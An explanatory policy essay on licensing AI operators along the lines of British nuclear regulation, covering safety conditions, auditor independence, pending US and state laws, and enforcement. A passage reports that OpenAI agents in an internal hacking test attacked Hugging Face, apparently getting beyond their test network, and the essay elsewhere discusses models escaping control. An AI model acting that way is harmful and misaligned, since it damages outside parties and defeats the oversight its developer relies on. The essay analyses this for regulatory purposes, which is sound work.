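| What they get | ChatGPT Plus | A chatbot and a public-service agent | No licence fee (normally $15 per user a month) and half-price usage |
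| Length | One year per person | Until 2030 | Several years |
| Supplier | OpenAI | Chosen by tender, with 50% domestic models | OpenAI |
| Planned start | May 2026 | Trial version in September 2026 | Announced in September 2026 |

ChatGPT Plus normally costs $20 a month, or $240 a year per person, so a year's subscription for everyone in Malta would cost $138 million at that price. The government presumably pays much less, but neither TechRadar nor Qazinform's *Malta to provide free ChatGPT Plus access to all citizens* gives the price. A year's subscription costs ten times as much as the million-token allowance in the example. Giving that allowance to all 52 million South Koreans would cost about $1.25 billion a year at $2.00 per million tokens.

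The reported terms of the Maltese agreement have little in common with a utility's, although OpenAI's George Osborne described the agreement as a sign that intelligence is "becoming a national utility". The terms give people a one-year subscription and do not set the price afterwards. By then many users will have a year of saved conversations and habits with one company's product. A credit that people could spend with any licensed operator would leave them freer to change supplier, and operators would have to compete for customers whose bills the government pays.

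## Which safety duties could a licence impose?

Unlike access rules, which protect people who want to use an AI service, safety conditions also protect people who never use it. Most safety laws set a standard for everyone and penalise those who fall short, often after someone gets hurt. A licensed operator, by contrast, needs permission before it starts. The regulator can tailor conditions to that company's models and data centres, and an operator that ignores them can lose its licence.

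Licensing also moves the burden of proof from officials to developers. If officials suspected that a new model could help someone attack a hospital's network, an ordinary law would require them to gather evidence about a system that only its developer knows well. With licensing, the developer would have to supply that evidence before release. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale make this shift central to *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024). They would treat high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer has justified it, for example by showing that it is accurate and doesn't discriminate.

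*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argues for regulating only the most capable foundation models. Such models can have dangerous abilities that nobody notices before release, and developers can't recall the weights once copies spread. The paper proposes safety standards and compulsory reporting, with licensing as one way to enforce them. It also warns that licensing could hold back competition. Some of its authors worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which could satisfy a licensing authority more easily than a start-up could. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, states his position in the title of his Brookings Institution essay, *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*.

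A bill that Anthropic has proposed to Congress would leave the burden of proof with the government. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model only if it posed an imminent risk. That risk would have to be of at least $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the evidence were inconclusive, the developer could sell the model, whereas under a licence it would have to wait.

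### How a British nuclear site licence works

Britain has licensed nuclear reactors since the 1960s. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains that each licence names one company, one site and the installations allowed there. The company needs the licence before it starts building, which ONR usually takes to be when the first structural concrete that matters for nuclear safety is poured. A bad foundation could make the reactor dangerous years later, when the foundation would be very hard to fix.

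To get the licence, the company has to show that the site is suitable and that it has the staff and management to run it safely. It doesn't yet need a finished safety report for construction. ONR then controls the dangerous steps through "hold points", where work stops until it consents. Typical hold points come before the company pours the first concrete, receives nuclear fuel for testing, starts the first chain reaction or makes later changes that could affect safety. At each one, the company normally submits a safety case, a written, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough.

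The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out the 36 standard conditions. Most of them set a goal and leave the method to the company, which must make and follow "adequate arrangements" for matters such as training and emergencies. ONR can require its approval for any part of the arrangements, and the company then can't change that part without further approval. This approach suits an industry whose plants differ, but the regulator needs enough expertise to recognise inadequate arrangements.

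Other conditions set exact requirements. The company must have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of its operations. It must send ONR a record of each meeting within 14 days, and give its reasons if it intends to reject the committee's advice. It may not run a plant unless the safety mechanisms are connected and working. If ONR orders a shutdown, the company needs consent to restart.

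ONR can change the conditions at any time, and it recovers its costs from the companies it regulates. A company can't sell its licence with the site, so the buyer has to apply for its own. ONR expects the buyer to keep most of the existing staff at first. Breaking a condition is a criminal offence, according to *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, a guide the Health and Safety Executive wrote before ONR became the regulator.

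No reactor is perfectly safe, so British law requires companies to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", which involves weighing the cost of a precaution against its benefit. Under that standard, the AI operator in the earlier example would struggle to defend saving $100 million on testing when the missed faults would cost the public $150 million.

### Seven conditions for an AI operator

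The table adapts the nuclear conditions to AI. The triggers and evidence are illustrations of what a regulator could ask for.

| Duty | Trigger | Evidence the operator must supply | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A new model, or an update that adds significant abilities | Full results, including failures and tests the regulator chose | Staged commissioning of new plant |
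| Written safety case | Each hold point, then a yearly review | An argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, with the limits on use that it assumes | Safety case and operating rules |
| Security of weights | The start of training | A list of every copy and who can reach it, and the results of trial break-ins | Controls on storing and moving nuclear material |
| Incident reporting | Serious harm, theft, loss of control or a near miss, including during tests | A first notice within a day, preserved logs, then the cause and the remedy | Notification and investigation of incidents |
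| Staffing and governance | The licence application, then any major reorganisation or change of owner | Names and qualifications of safety staff, and records of advice the company rejected | Safety committee and organisational capability |
| Financial cover | The first test that could harm outsiders | Insurance or a reserved fund | Compulsory cover for claims by third parties |
| Tested means of shutdown | The first use with access to outside systems, then regular drills | Timed results, and a plan for customers who depend on the model | Shutdown on the regulator's order |

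Developers can already test their models, but passing tests proves less than it seems to. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that fails a fraction *p* of requests has a 5% chance of passing *n* tests in a row when *p* is about 3/*n*. A model that passes 30,000 tests in a row could therefore still fail once in 10,000 requests, which would mean 100,000 failures a day if it answers a billion requests a day. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once a day would take about three billion tests without a failure. Even this assumes that the test questions resemble real ones, which they won't if customers are deliberately trying to get round the safeguards.

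A safety case can fill some of the gap by combining different kinds of evidence. An operator might argue that its model can't design a working pathogen or, if it can, that filters block nearly all such requests and staff would notice repeated attempts. The regulator could then turn the assumptions behind that argument into operating limits. If the argument relies on a filter, the operator would not be allowed to switch it off for a favoured customer.

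The nuclear comparison is weakest for safety cases. Engineers can calculate how hot a reactor core will get and test the steel around it, but nobody can reliably work out from a model's weights how it will behave in a new situation. A regulator might therefore receive a long, well-organised safety case and still not know whether its central claim is true. The company writing the safety case also has an interest in concluding that its model is safe, so the credibility of the evidence depends heavily on outside auditors.

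AI models also change more often than reactors do. A nuclear company has to classify modifications by their importance for safety, and ONR can require the company to get consent for the significant ones. Under a similar rule, an AI operator could correct a model's spelling without consent, but would need it for extra training that made the model much better at hacking. The regulator should decide which changes need consent, because the operator would lose $50 million for every month a better model was delayed, and so would have a reason to classify changes as minor.

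The rules on nuclear material are a good model for securing weights. A British nuclear company needs consent to send most nuclear material anywhere in the country that isn't a relevant nuclear site. It must keep a record of each consignment for 30 years, or 50 if the consignment is lost or stolen. An AI operator could similarly need consent to copy weights to another data centre. However, a thief who copies weights leaves the original behind, so checking that the weights are still there won't reveal the theft. Nuclear companies must also ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that no leak of radioactive material goes undetected. The equivalent for an AI operator would be to monitor large transfers of data out of its network.

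Taken literally, this condition would prevent a licensed developer from publishing its model weights. Open-weight models provide much of the competition for the leading developers, so applying the condition to every model would reduce that competition. A regulator could limit it to models that have shown dangerous abilities in tests or are large enough to make such abilities likely.

Incident reports are easy to require, and they let operators learn from each other's near misses. Staffing conditions would cover decisions that most laws leave to management. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can halt a reorganisation that may affect safety, and companies must report changes in ownership of 5% or more within ten days of learning about them. Under a similar staffing condition, an AI company would have to explain why safety work would not suffer before it could break up its safety team.

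A licence could require financial cover for harm larger than the company can pay for. Suppose the hypothetical operator has $10 billion in assets and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected cost to the public is $50 million a year. The owners can lose only the $10 billion, so their expected loss is about $10 million a year, and they would turn down a $20 million precaution that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance could bring the owners' expected cost closer to the public's.

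British nuclear companies must pay for the damage they cause even if nobody can prove they were at fault. They must have insurance or other funds up to a legal limit, and people can claim for 30 years after an accident. Insurers would have almost no history of large AI accidents to base premiums on, so a regulator might have to start by requiring a modest amount of cover or create a fund that all operators pay into.

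Shutting down a model is difficult because it may be running in dozens of data centres, some of which belong to other companies. The operator would use the list of copies kept for security to find what to stop. The interruption to customers is a bigger problem, since a hospital might rely on the model in the middle of the night. The operator could keep an older, approved model ready to take over, and run a drill to see how long the change took and what broke. Drills also matter because a company that has never stopped its main product may hesitate when an inspector tells it to.

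Some duties should continue after the service ends. When a British nuclear site loses its licence, the company that held it generally stays responsible until the radiation danger has gone. An AI operator that retired a dangerous model would similarly have to guard the weights or delete every copy.

### The National AI Charter Act framework

Pramila Jayapal's framework of October 2026 contains most of these duties and many others. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) describes a system that combines the bank-style charter with the kind of testing governments require for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

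Under a proposal reported by Broadband Breakfast, Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which would also manage testing and check compliance. Charter fees would fund the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. Companies would have to renew their charters after ten years.

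Approval by Congress would give elected politicians direct control over the largest companies. It would also turn each application into a lobbying campaign. American states once chartered companies through individual acts of the legislature, but they moved to general rules in the nineteenth century, partly because the old system encouraged favouritism. A company's market value isn't a good measure of danger, since a small developer could train a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens. AI could change a great deal during a ten-year licence, so safety would depend mostly on the conditions that apply between renewals.

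Government staff would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities and decide whether the company could release them. Officials and certified non-profit organisations could test them again once they were in use. Each company would have to keep an emergency shutdown system that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. Its executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, which would have seats for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

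Rep. Jayapal's framework would let companies own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. AI companies couldn't run search or social media services, or own businesses in industries such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. Infrastructure companies and AI systems companies also couldn't share directors, take stakes in each other or agree on exclusive bundles. When asked, Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to give up either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

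This separation goes further than the one Narechania and Sitaraman proposed between cloud computing and the layers above it. The invented operator owns its data centre, so it could not also own the model. Separation might weaken the large companies, but it would complicate a shutdown, because one company would control the machines and another the model. A charter would therefore have to bind both companies.

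Other terms concern data and work. Companies would have to get permission and pay to use copyrighted works, trade secrets or people's likenesses. They couldn't use certain surveillance data, such as records of people's location or shopping, or force employees to train the systems meant to replace them. They would also have to recognise and bargain with unions. A "Monopoly Data Tax" and civil penalties would fund AI Bonds, which are payments to Americans.

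Existing federal and state laws would stay in force, and states could adopt stricter ones. A company that broke certain laws would also breach its charter and could lose it. A British nuclear licence covers only nuclear safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation checks other matters before granting one, but enforces them under separate laws. An AI authority that had to enforce rules on wages, copyright and pandemics with one staff could easily neglect the rarest and most serious risks.

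The proposed ban on dangerous models is too broad. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal writes that the system would ban the deployment of models with catastrophic risks, including any scenario in which AI could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. Almost any good chatbot could help a criminal write a convincing email, so if a bill used that wording, the authority would have to ban nearly every model or ignore part of the law. The British standard of reducing risks as far as is reasonably practicable would be easier to apply.

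The framework does not define "AI company". A narrow definition might cover a dozen developers, while a broad one might include a supermarket that fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer complaints, which would then have to stop running either its shops or its chatbot.

Jayapal had not introduced the framework as a bill when Saxena reported on it on 4 December 2026. Its prospects have improved somewhat since October. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump opposes restrictions on the industry, and overriding his veto would normally take about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for the framework, which is far from certain, an override would need substantial Republican support.

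### What the law requires now

China comes closest to licensing AI services. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*. A company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, officials can delay a launch until they are satisfied. But China built the system largely to control what people read, and the measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

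The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers do not need a licence or the European Commission's consent to release such a model, although the Commission can later restrict it or order a recall.

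California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The law also requires incident reports and protects employees who disclose dangers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar disclosure and reporting duties and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

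Neither state requires developers to get their plans approved. A company could comply with much of the law by publishing a weak plan and following it, and the main pressure to improve would come from critics who read the plan. Under a licence, the regulator could reject the plan before the company released the model. But the state laws are much cheaper to run, and they give future regulators plans and incident reports to learn from before writing licence conditions.

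### Would a licence have covered the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). The test involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

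A licence to serve the public would not have covered this, because the model had no customers. OpenAI was testing it before release, as a release licence would require. Strict testing before release could even increase the number of dangerous experiments companies run.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. It covers systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

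| Rule | Would it have covered the July test? |
|---|---|
| A licence only for public service | No, because OpenAI had not released the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Probably not, because it excludes structured tests and systems that companies don't offer to others |
| National AI Charter Act framework (proposed) | Probably, because the charter covers the whole company, but approval of releases alone would come too late |
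| China's interim measures | No, because they cover services for the public in mainland China |
| EU AI Act | Mostly not, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market |
| California's SB 53 | Partly, because large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use |

Nuclear licensing avoids the gap because it starts before the reactor produces anything to sell. Testing a reactor is itself dangerous, so the Office for Nuclear Regulation can require consent for each stage, including the arrival of the first fuel. The company has to put suitably qualified people in charge of the tests and keep full records of the results.

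An AI licence could work the same way. A developer would need one before training a model above a certain size, and there would be a hold point before any test that asked the model to attack computers. To pass the hold point, the company would have to show that the test network had no route to the internet, that somebody was watching the agents and that staff could stop them quickly. Routine tests, such as those of a model's arithmetic, wouldn't need permission, so most research could continue as before. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for development as well as for deployment, and the July attack considerably strengthens their case for covering development.

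Incident reporting would probably have done less than monitoring to stop the attack, because a company can report only what it has already noticed. A prompt notice might still have helped Hugging Face limit the damage and warned other developers running similar tests.

A hold point might not have prevented the attack either. If OpenAI had believed its test network was secure, it would have said so in its safety case, and a regulator that only read the document might have agreed. The regulator would have had a better chance of finding the weakness if it had sent its own specialists to try to get out of the network before the agents did.

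## Who would audit the operators, and could the audits be trusted?

An operator can send accounts, usage figures and a safety case to its regulator, but someone outside the company has to check that they are true. The regulator can use its own staff or rely on private auditors. Either way, whoever does the checking needs to see the right evidence and have no reason to hide what they find.

### What would an auditor check?

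The earlier conditions on price, billing, access and safety each need a different kind of audit.

| Subject | Typical question | Access needed | Could a second auditor repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and accounts | Is the fee for the model inflated? | Ledgers, contracts and the accounts of related companies | Yes, from the same records |
| The meter | Did the model produce the tokens on the bill? | Usage logs, billing records and test accounts | Yes, with new requests |
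| Equal treatment | Do rivals wait longer for replies? | Anonymous test accounts, queue records and the list of refused applicants | Mostly |
| Safety | Could the model help someone build a weapon? | The model with and without its filters, internal test results, incident logs and staff interviews | Only in part |

The cost audit is closest to ordinary accounting. To check the meter, the auditor should collect the logs directly from the machines, since researchers have shown that a dishonest provider can defeat audits that rely on evidence it supplies. The auditor's account must be kept secret in tests of equal treatment, because an operator that recognises it can give it fast replies.

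A safety audit needs the most access. Auditors have to test the model both with and without its filter, because a filter can hide a dangerous ability until someone gets round it. They also need access to unreleased models, like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack, and to the company's engineers, who know whether anyone follows its written safety rules.

Engineers will speak freely to auditors only if the company can't punish them for it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) protects safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, to a manager, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't list the outside auditor that it requires large developers to hire. Other laws may protect some conversations with auditors, but a licence should do so explicitly.

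### Auditors hired by the operator

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault at an AI operator. If the auditor reports the fault, there is a 50% chance that the operator will replace it, which would cost the auditor $10 million in future profit. Reporting therefore costs the auditor $5 million on average. If the auditor hides the fault, there is a 5% chance that the regulator will find out and bar it from auditing anyone, which would cost it $40 million. Hiding the fault therefore costs only $2 million on average, so a purely selfish auditor would keep quiet.

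The regulator can make honesty the better choice by rechecking enough audits to raise the chance of discovery to 20%, at which point hiding the fault costs $8 million on average. It can also assign the auditor and pay it from a common fund, so that the operator can't replace the auditor for writing an unfavorable report.

### The Gujarat trial

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested both changes together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required certain highly polluting factories to hire a private firm each year to measure their air and water pollution. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But factories could reportedly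 buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, which was much less than the measurements cost, so some auditors had probably stopped taking them.

The trial ran for two years from 2009 and covered 473 factories, mostly textile mills, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the factories to a new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
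| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund paid 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, without warning the factory |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

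Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories audited under the usual system. For particles in smoke, the factories' own auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from picking better auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still recorded suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

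About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. Limiting the influence of a few extremely high readings in the comparison group reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

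This pattern fits how Gujarat's regulator used its powers. It kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the electricity or water of about one factory in ten. Honest audits therefore put the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

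The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes also support each other. A factory could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the results, and rechecks alone would still give auditors a reason to seem lenient to future clients.

### How much of this applies to AI?

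The trial shows that an auditor's honesty can depend heavily on who hires it, and there is no obvious reason AI auditors would differ. But it provides little evidence about whether an honest AI auditor could find the truth. The pollution in smoke can be measured, and the colleges usually repeated a reading within a couple of weeks. A second auditor could also repeat a test of an AI operator's meter or response times.

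Safety audits are harder to recheck, because if a second team gets past a safeguard that the first team approved, the first team may have lied or may have been less skilled or less lucky. Rechecking 20% of audits deterred the selfish auditor in the earlier example because each recheck was sure to expose a lie. If only one recheck in four exposes it, the chance of discovery falls back to 5% and the auditor hides the fault again.

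Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical idea from the economist David Rahman that could help. Whoever employs a monitor can secretly change what it monitors and see whether it reports the change. An AI regulator could plant a known weakness in a copy of a model and pay auditors partly according to whether they find it. That would test their skill as well as their honesty, though only for the kinds of weakness the regulator had thought of.

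Random assignment may also achieve less in AI than in the trial, which had 42 audit firms and hundreds of factories in its first year. AI has only a few leading developers, and perhaps not many more firms able to audit them, so an assigned auditor might still hope for other work from the same company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would also give auditors and developers more time to become friendly.

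### Inspectors who work on site

American nuclear plants use a third arrangement, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its own employees at each plant, where they see what happens on ordinary days. Gujarat's auditors made appointments, so a factory could clean up before the visit. An inspector based at an AI company could sit in on the planning of a dangerous test and ask that day whether the network was really closed. An annual auditor would probably hear about the test months later.

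Auditors who work beside the same people for years risk losing their impartiality. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The nuclear commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant partly for this reason.

On-site inspectors would be a modest cost for large companies. If a regulator placed 20 inspectors at each of six AI companies and each inspector cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $60 million. The invented operator's share would be $10 million, or 0.25% of its $4.0 billion revenue. Recruiting inspectors would be harder, because AI companies can usually pay qualified people much more than a government can. The inspectors would be most useful for safety, because accountants can examine ledgers remotely and equal-treatment tests work better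 from outside the company.

### The audit rules so far

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits by law. From 2028, under SB 315, any company that develops the most powerful models and has revenue above $500 million a year must hire an outside auditor annually. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois based much of the law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which don't require independent audits.

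The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings. But the auditor can still hope the developer will hire it again next year. The law also doesn't require the state to certify auditors, and it doesn't limit how long one can serve the same client. These are two of the safeguards that failed in Gujarat.

The auditor has to judge whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own safety plan, but doesn't have to judge whether the plan is good enough. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but can make it read them on the premises and restrict note-taking. A developer might also argue that "materials" means only documents, so the auditor has no right to test the model.

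Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but it must explain in general terms what it removed and why. The company under audit therefore first decides what the state, as well as the public, can see. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which the invented operator takes in every two hours or so, and up to $3 million for later violations.

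Illinois could move towards the Gujarat system by charging large developers a levy to pay auditors assigned by the state. The Illinois General Assembly has already imposed a similar levy, which makes these developers share the cost of administering the law.

In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills that deal mainly with AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. A June version of AB 1405 on CalMatters gave the state until 1 January 2029 to set up the registry. The bills appear to regulate audits but not to require developers to have them. A registry would help a regulator exclude dishonest auditors, but it wouldn't change who hires the remaining auditors.

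Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act for discussion in June 2026. It would create a national audit system. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that large developers would have to hire "independent verification organizations" licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. These verifiers would examine each developer twice a year, and again whenever CAISI's director asked, and send their reports to the director. They could also refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to do so if they found an imminent risk of catastrophe.

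Unlike the Illinois auditors, the federal verifiers would assess whether a developer's safety plan was adequate. State attorneys general could choose to receive the confidential findings, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Trahan's office adds that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million. CAISI could also pay technical experts above the normal federal pay scale.

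The verification rules would expire after three years. For the same three years, the draft would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and DLA Piper thinks these could include the Illinois law. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Their party won the House in November, so the draft would probably need large changes to pass.

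Trahan told Hendrix that the verifiers would "embed" within developers. AI companies have volunteered something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it.

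| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who sees the results? | When does it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The state and the public, with redactions | Audits from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Presumably the company that wants the audit | Presumably the same company | Depends on the purpose of the audit | Registry due by January 2029 |
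| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer, from a licensed group | Presumably the developer | CAISI, and state attorneys general who ask | Not yet law |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Presumably whomever the company allows | Signed in September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably depends on the agreement with the developer | Promised in September 2026 |

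None of these schemes clearly takes the choice of auditor away from the company. Embedded evaluators could see as much as a nuclear inspector does, but unlike the inspector, they may need the company's approval to keep their jobs. A licence could fix this by letting the regulator select the evaluators and receive their reports directly.

### Could governments license private regulators?

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that private firms write and enforce detailed rules as well as check compliance. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that could show they achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to develop better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI handled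 them.

Hadfield and Clark are trying to solve two problems. Governments struggle to turn broad goals into technical rules for a fast-changing industry, but an industry that writes its own rules makes political choices that voters should control. Under their plan, elected governments would make those choices and specialist regulators would work out the methods. One regulator could work in many countries, with a licence from each. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer of these regulators.

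The federal draft borrows part of this idea. Trahan's office argues that private verifiers are more agile than a federal agency. Several verifiers would presumably compete for developers' business, but they would refer violations to prosecutors, whereas Hadfield and Clark's regulators could impose penalties themselves. Virginia has been more cautious, with a law that requires officials to study whether such organisations would work.

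The obvious objection is that AI companies will choose whichever regulator is easiest on them, so private regulators will compete to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. Hadfield and Clark want the government to audit whether the regulators achieve the results it has set, and to write rules that keep competition honest. They don't expect private regulation to suit every circumstance.

Auditing results works best when failures are common enough to count. A government would soon notice if one regulator's banks approved twice as much fraud as another's, but AI disasters should be far rarer. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly risk of disaster at each client to one in 1,000, while a lenient one allows one in 100. If each has five clients for ten years, the chance of seeing no disaster is 95% for the strict regulator and 61% for the lenient one. The lenient regulator's record would look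 bad only after a disaster had happened.

For rare risks, the government would therefore have to judge the regulators' work directly, for instance by planting weaknesses and checking how many the regulators find. It could also assign regulators to companies and give more business to the regulators that find the most weaknesses. Regulators would still compete to invent better tests, but they would no longer need to please the companies they regulate.

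## What happens when an operator breaks its licence or goes bankrupt?

An audit protects the public only if the regulator acts on the findings. Regulators usually start with mild measures and get tougher if the operator doesn't comply. An improvement notice sets out what the operator must fix and by when. If the operator misses the deadline, the regulator can fine it, restrict part of its business or suspend its licence. The last step is to revoke the licence permanently.

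Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes similar steps for AI. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. A regulator could also ban a developer from releasing new models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

The ban on new models is especially useful because it penalises the operator while customers keep the service they already have. The hypothetical operator in the earlier example saved only $100 million a year by testing its models less thoroughly. A six-month ban would cost it $300 million, because it loses $50 million for each month a better model is delayed.

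### Why revocation is hard to threaten

The more people depend on a service, the less credible a threat to close it becomes. The reduced testing in that example cost the public $150 million a year. Suppose that closing the service would cost its customers $2 billion in lost work and hurried moves to other suppliers. Revoking the licence would then do about 13 times as much damage as a year of the breach, and the operator knows this. But if a new operator could take over in a weekend at a cost of $100 million, revocation would cost less than letting the breach continue for a year.

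Governments have several ways to replace a company without closing its service. Step-in rights are contract terms that let the authority, or the operator's lenders, take over temporarily and appoint a new manager. Lenders want these rights because they usually recover more from a working service than from a cancelled contract. In special administration, a court appoints an administrator whose main duty is to keep an essential service running until someone rescues or buys it, whereas an ordinary administrator works mainly for the creditors.

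A supplier of last resort is a healthy company that takes on a failed company's customers when the regulator tells it to. Ring-fencing applies before a failure and keeps the operator's cash and assets separate from its owners' other businesses and debts. Problems in Britain's water and energy industries have recently strained these tools.

### Thames Water

Thames Water, Britain's largest water company, has about 16 million customers and debts of around £20 billion. In March 2024 its investors called it "uninvestible" and refused to put in more money (Sandle, *Britain’s Thames Water says creditors back $3.8 billion funding lifeline*). Creditors provided an emergency loan of £3 billion. After a rescue by the American investment firm KKR collapsed in 2025, the main hope of avoiding special administration was London & Valley Water, a group of more than 100 creditors.

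City AM's *Thames Water creditors offer ‘best and final’ rescue funding deal* reported in March 2026 that a group of Thames Water's creditors had offered to write off nearly a third of what the company owed them. In June the environment secretary said the plan didn't do enough for customers or the environment. The next prime minister, Andy Burnham, called nationalisation the best solution. A source close to the creditors replied that they could go to court to recover their money if the government took control, according to Reuters' *Thames Water creditors propose 'golden share' to avoid nationalization* (2026).

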